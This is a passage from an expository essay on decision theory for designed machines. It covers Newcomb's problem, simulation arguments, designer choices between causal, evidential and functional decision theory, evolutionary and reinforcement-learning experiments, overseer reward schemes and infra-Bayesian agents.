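Neal recommends two-boxing when the predictor relies on categories, but he thinks a causal theorist may have a reason to take one box if the predictor is almost never wrong. Some people's choices depend on which memory happens to surface, or on whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To be right 99.99 per cent of the time, a predictor would have to foresee even these choices, and he could do that only by simulating people's thoughts and surroundings in detail. On a functionalist view of the mind, whether something is conscious depends on how it works, not what it is made of. The simulated participant would then be conscious too, and she couldn't tell that she wasn't the real one. If a participant has an even chance of being either, CDT favours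 one-boxing by $499,500, as calculated earlier.

Predictability doesn't take away a person's choices here. A better predictor gives her more to decide, because if she is the simulation, her choice determines whether he fills the box.

This reasoning depends on her caring about the real participant's winnings even if she is the simulation. If she cared only about herself, her choice would matter to her only if she were real, and CDT would favour taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who never knows which of the two she is. If simulations aren't conscious, she can be sure she is real, and he thinks she should then take both boxes.

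She also shouldn't assume that all her simulations will do what she does. Suppose the predictor runs three of them and goes by the majority. If she and they all take one box with probability p, she has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box loses her $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The options are equally good when

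3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = 1/4 × $1,000

Her expected payoff is highest at p ≈ 0.99983. Randomising like this is worth only eight cents more than always taking one box, but it shows that she does slightly better if they don't all have to make the same choice.

Quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state, so nobody knows whether a simulation could be good enough. A digital program in an artificial environment, however, would be easy to copy and simulate perfectly. Neal doesn't assume that such a program should choose as a human should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one. If a predictor proved what the program would choose instead of running it, the program would have no reason to suspect that it was a simulation. CDT would then favour taking both boxes, even if the predictor never made a mistake.

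## Which decision procedure should a designer build?

The people who write or train a program choose the dispositions it starts with, whereas nobody chooses the ones she starts life with. They can make that choice before any predictor has examined the program, and they don't have to change themselves to do it.

### Before and after the forecast

Suppose a designer is building a machine that will face Newcomb's problem and give her whatever it wins. After she finishes the program, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time reads it and fills the boxes, and then the machine chooses. She can expect $990,000 from a one-boxer and $11,000 from a two-boxer, so she should build the one-boxer whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory. An agent who binds herself before the prediction can expect the same amounts, but she needs a device to hold her to the plan if she is later reluctant.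 The designer can avoid that need by building a machine that is never reluctant to take one box.

A designer who uses causal decision theory should make a program cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its copy if she writes it before the copying, but defect if she can alter only one of the players afterwards. Timing mattered in the same way for Soares and Fallenstein's self-modifying agent.

A machine that cooperates can do better than one that defects even if its opponent isn't an exact copy. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the opponent makes the same choice as the machine nine times in ten, a machine that cooperates averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and one that defects averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a machine could play such a game with its own programmers, who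 know its workings well enough to predict it.

Causal and evidential designers no longer agree if the predictor makes his forecast before the designer chooses what to build. Suppose he studied her notes instead of the machine, and put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to build a one-boxer. The designer then faces Newcomb's problem herself, so a causal designer builds a two-boxer and an evidential designer builds a one-boxer. A causal designer who doesn't know when the forecast was made should still build a one-boxer, unless she is almost certain that it came before her choice.

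The same disagreement arises if her decision is evidence about what other designers are doing. Suppose hundreds of people with the same training are writing programs that will later meet in Prisoner's Dilemmas, and none of the programs can examine its opponent. A causal designer takes the other programs as given and builds a defector, while an evidential designer may build a cooperator because doing so is evidence that the others are building cooperators too.

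### Designing for an unknown environment

Designers rarely know which predictors a machine will meet. Schwarz uses the term "pre-emptive binding" for committing oneself to one-boxing without knowing whether one will ever face Newcomb's problem. A designer who makes a general-purpose machine a one-boxer does this on the machine's behalf, so she has to worry about Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for agents who would take both boxes in the original problem. If the predictor and the demon never make mistakes, the machines win these amounts:

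| | In Newcomb's problem | In Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Machine that two-boxes in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Both machines take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Let p be the chance that the machine will face the original problem, given that it will face exactly one of the two. The one-boxer does better when

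p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 > p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

This rearranges to 1,999,000 × p > 1,000,000, or p > 0.50025. The threshold is slightly above one half because the one-boxer gives up $1,000 in the original problem. A designer who thinks the two problems are equally likely should build a two-boxer, but the expected gain is only $500.

Schwarz concludes that without more information about the world, we can't say which disposition would do better. A designer often has such information. For example, if her machine will borrow money from lenders who inspect its program, she can expect them to reward a tendency to repay, and she has no reason to expect anyone to punish it.

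Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Functional Decision Theory* that no theory is safe from a problem that punishes agents for what they would do in a different problem. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. These agents would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else, but this wouldn't make their rule a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claims for FDT to fair problems. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent one-boxes. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by their standard because the demon responds to what the agent would do in a different problem.

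Schwarz doesn't see why Newcomb's Revenge is any less fair than Newcomb's problem. The original predictor in effect gives a million to anyone he believes has a one-boxing disposition, and the demon does the same for two-boxers. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy for that very problem determines whether the million is there, whereas no policy for Newcomb's Revenge affects what the demon does. This difference matters to someone who wants to know how well a theory handles the problem the agent faces. It shouldn't matter to a designer, who loses as much money to an unfair demon as to a fair one, though she can ignore demons if they are rare.

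Nobody has defined fairness exactly, either. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which a copy of an FDT agent chooses an act, and any player who chooses the same act is punished. An FDT agent playing this game always loses, while a causal agent might win. The outcome depends only on how the players act, yet the game seems unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with how a causal agent would do if it had to act differently from a copy of itself, but they don't know how to find a matching game for every problem.

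### Selection in place of a designer

Evolution could also determine an agent's decision procedure, by making successful procedures more common. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* reports Noah Topper's simulations of this, in which agents play 100 rounds of a game in each generation. The simulation then copies 1 per cent of the agents, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1 per cent, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also reassigns 0.1 per cent to a random type.

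The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma among 10,000 agents. A third of them follow FDT, a third always cooperate, and a third always defect, as causal agents would. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90 per cent of the time. The FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent, because otherwise the opponent is unlikely to be running the same decision function. In the first generation they average 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they then come to dominate the population. If the signal is right 60 per cent of the time or less, the FDT agents always defect and do no better than the causal agents. They begin to win at around 65 per cent accuracy.

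FDT agents also take over when about nine agents in ten are causal at the start, but only because agents randomly change type. These changes gradually make FDT agents more common, until they meet one another often enough for cooperation to benefit them. When Topper switched the changes off, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

The FDT agents do better because they cooperate with their own kind, which doesn't require FDT. Agents that simply cooperated whenever the signal indicated that the other agent was of their own type would have done just as well. The population also contains no impostors, agents that send the same signal as FDT agents but defect. An impostor would earn 10 from an FDT agent that mistook it for another FDT agent, whereas two FDT agents that recognise each other earn only 7 each.

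In the second game, 3,000 agents, half of them causal and half following FDT, face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The larger reward is 10,000, the smaller is 1,000, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An FDT agent can expect 9,910 and a causal agent 1,100. FDT agents spread so quickly that after 200 generations it makes no difference if every agent was causal at the start. With a larger reward H, a smaller reward L and accuracy R, leaving the smaller reward behind is the better policy when

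(2R − 1) × H > R × L

When this condition fails, FDT agents take both boxes too, and neither type has an advantage. Topper also tried six runs with random rewards and accuracies, and FDT agents quickly took over in three of them.

In the third game, 10,000 agents each guess a number from 0 to 100 and earn more the closer they are to two-thirds of the average guess. A third of them guess at random. In the first round, the causal agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. The population eventually settles at about 78 per cent FDT agents and 22 per cent causal agents.

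This result is weak evidence about CDT, because the simulation makes each causal agent leave the other causal agents out of its estimate of the average. Topper admits that this may be a rather shallow way to model them. A causal agent could predict the others' guesses even though it can't influence them. If both types predicted everyone correctly in the first round, they would all guess 20 and do equally well.

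The first two games are more informative, but they are designed to favour agents that look cooperative. Opponents and predictors respond to each agent as it is now, and no demon punishes one-boxers. A designer who follows causal decision theory and expected an environment like this would build agents that behave like the ones that win these games.

### Leaving the work to the machine

It is hard to write a procedure that handles every predictor a machine might meet, and nobody has fully specified FDT. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, mentions the option of leaving the choice of procedure to the machine. The designer would build a causal agent with the right aims and let it turn itself into Son-of-CDT.

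A causal agent will serve the designer's aims as well as any other if its program can affect the world only through the acts it produces. But if other people can read the program, the best one to run depends on who they are and how they will respond. A capable causal agent could investigate this itself and install whichever successor would have the best effects, even if no simple formula described that successor.

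But this plan can do badly even by causal standards, because somebody may copy the original program before the machine rewrites it. In Retro Blackmail, this cost a causal agent $100 million. A designer can prevent the loss by making the machine refuse blackmail demands from the start. CDT recommends that she do so, because the blackmailer doesn't yet have the program when she makes this choice. A causal designer who expects somebody to read the original program should therefore build the policy she wants into it, rather than rely on the machine to adopt that policy later.

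Evidentialists and defenders of FDT also object that son-of-CDT will ignore forecasts that predate it, as well as distant agents whose choices match its own but whom it can't influence. Someone who thinks the machine's choice bears on theirs may regard this as an enormous loss, which the machine's own decision procedure will never lead it to correct. A causal theorist will answer that no machine could affect those agents, so the designer loses nothing.

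The machine's origins might also count against it if a stronger agent chose to exploit anything that used to be a causal agent. One reply is that the stronger agent would struggle to define which agents are a causal agent's successors. Some human designers follow CDT, so their programs also result from a causal agent's choices, whatever decision theory the programs use. If the stronger agent punished everything that a causal agent had helped bring about, it would have to punish nearly everyone.

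A designer could also keep CDT and build a machine that suspects it is the predictor's simulation, as in the cases Cooper and colleagues study. This can permit bad policies as well as the best one, so she would have to make sure the machine settled on a good one.

### Procedures that a machine learns

Designers often don't write a decision procedure. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the acts that have brought the highest rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines programs of a common type that keep a running estimate of each act's value.

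In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the program's policy, but if the policy is to choose at random, he doesn't know which act will come up. If the program takes one box with probability p, he fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are then

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

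The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But for any given p, taking both boxes pays 5 more, so the program takes both more and more often and ends up earning an average of 5.

Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a program keeps trying every act, learns accurate values and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if, given that policy, no other act would be better. In their Newcomb problem, only two-boxing meets this condition. A program that stopped experimenting early could get stuck on one-boxing and succeed, but only because it never found out that taking both boxes pays more.

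Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that chooses the act with the best record, apart from occasional experiments, can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching between the cities.

What the program learns also depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem if he predicts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the program can't surprise him by randomising. One-boxing is then followed by larger rewards, and the program can learn to do it. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an earlier experiment in which unmodified learning programs reached the solution with maximum expected utility, which in discussions of Newcomb's problem usually means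 one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to be only partly like Newcomb's problem. They give the example of a self-driving car that drives cautiously on randomly chosen days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and caution may do much better than aggression. But if every car of that type is cautious, people learn they can cut in front of them, and the cars' journeys take longer. A designer who relied on the randomized trial would overrate the cautious policy.

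### How the overseer calculates the reward

Whoever assigns a machine's rewards can change the decision theory that it follows in practice. Oesterheld models a machine that tries to maximize its score from an overseer, who scores each act by her estimate of how much good it did. He assumes that the machine already understands its situation and makes a single decision, and that the overseer knows everything the machine knows.

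Suppose the machine faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer sees how much money it wins, she scores it on that amount. The score then depends on what was in the boxes, so a causal machine takes both and an evidential machine takes one.

Now suppose that she sees only the act and has to estimate the winnings. If she estimates them evidentially, she scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. Even a causal machine will then take one box, because its act causes the score. If she estimates them causally, two-boxing scores $1,000 more, and even an evidential machine will take both. When the machine and the overseer follow different theories, the results are:

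| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal machine, evidential overseer | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential machine, causal overseer | One box | Both boxes |

A causal overseer who can't see the money therefore has to choose between scoring the machine accurately and teaching it to choose as she thinks it should. She agrees that a machine that took one box has probably won about $900,000, because once it has acted, its act is evidence of what the box contained. But if she gives it that score, she trains it to take one box, which she considers a mistake.

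### Planning for the worst case

A designer could also build a machine that compares whole policies and allows for its own ignorance. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat several descriptions of the world as possible without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one.

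If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy R expects one-boxing with probability p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R). The average value of the policy is therefore

10 × [p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R)] + (1 − p)

This rises with p when 10 × (2R − 1) > 1, so the agent should take one box if R is above 0.55 and both if it is below. The agent did so consistently in the simulations.

This is weak evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It doesn't test the worst-case rule either, because an agent that knows the whole set-up has only one description of the world to consider, so an ordinary agent that compared policies by their average value would make the same choice.

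Another of their experiments does test the worst-case rule. An agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and in risky worlds the one with more frequent rewards also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss, compared with the best possible policy, was 9.6. An ordinary agent that wrongly put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent had a median loss of 609.6, but one that started with the right probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary agent with the right probability. A designer should therefore prefer the infra-Bayesian agent only if she expects enough danger, or has little idea how much to expect. Aryal and colleagues haven't yet extended the method beyond small problems with a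 finite number of outcomes.

### Good design and rational choice

A machine that takes one box because its designer wrote "take one box" into it may not be choosing at all. Schwarz says this of agents who have bound themselves and now blindly carry out the plan. The designer could instead write a program that compares the possible outputs of its decision function, as FDT requires, and takes one box as a result. She could also write one that compares causal effects and takes both boxes. Both machines would behave as she built them, but if deliberating on the basis of reasons is enough for choice, both would be choosing. Whether each chooses rationally depends on whether it uses the right standard, regardless of who gave it that standard.

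Even if a designer was right to build a machine that follows a certain decision procedure, that doesn't settle whether the machine acts rationally when it follows it. A causal theorist can say that the designer acted rationally in building a machine that would act irrationally. Parfit said much the same of a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational in order to defeat a robber. A defender of FDT can agree with the causal theorist about every line of the program but will say that the machine acted rationally too.

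Oesterheld notes that even someone who has identified the right decision theory may want to build a machine that follows a different one. Both CDT and EDT recommend replacing themselves in some situations, so a person convinced of either may have good reason not to install it. Designers also have to consider how long a procedure takes to run and whether they can check what it will do, though neither consideration shows that an act is rational.

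Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, also points out that someone deciding what to program into a machine can dismiss a problem because the machine will never face it, but a theory of ideal rationality has to give the right answer there too. So a designer can ignore Bomb, in which FDT tells an agent to take a box that visibly contains a bomb, if she is sure that nothing like it will happen.

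But suppose the designer does have to supply machines for Bomb, and the predictor examines each finished machine. Machines that always take the left box will almost never find a bomb in it, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend building them. MacAskill could build them too without withdrawing his objection to FDT, because that objection is about what an agent should do once it can see the bomb.
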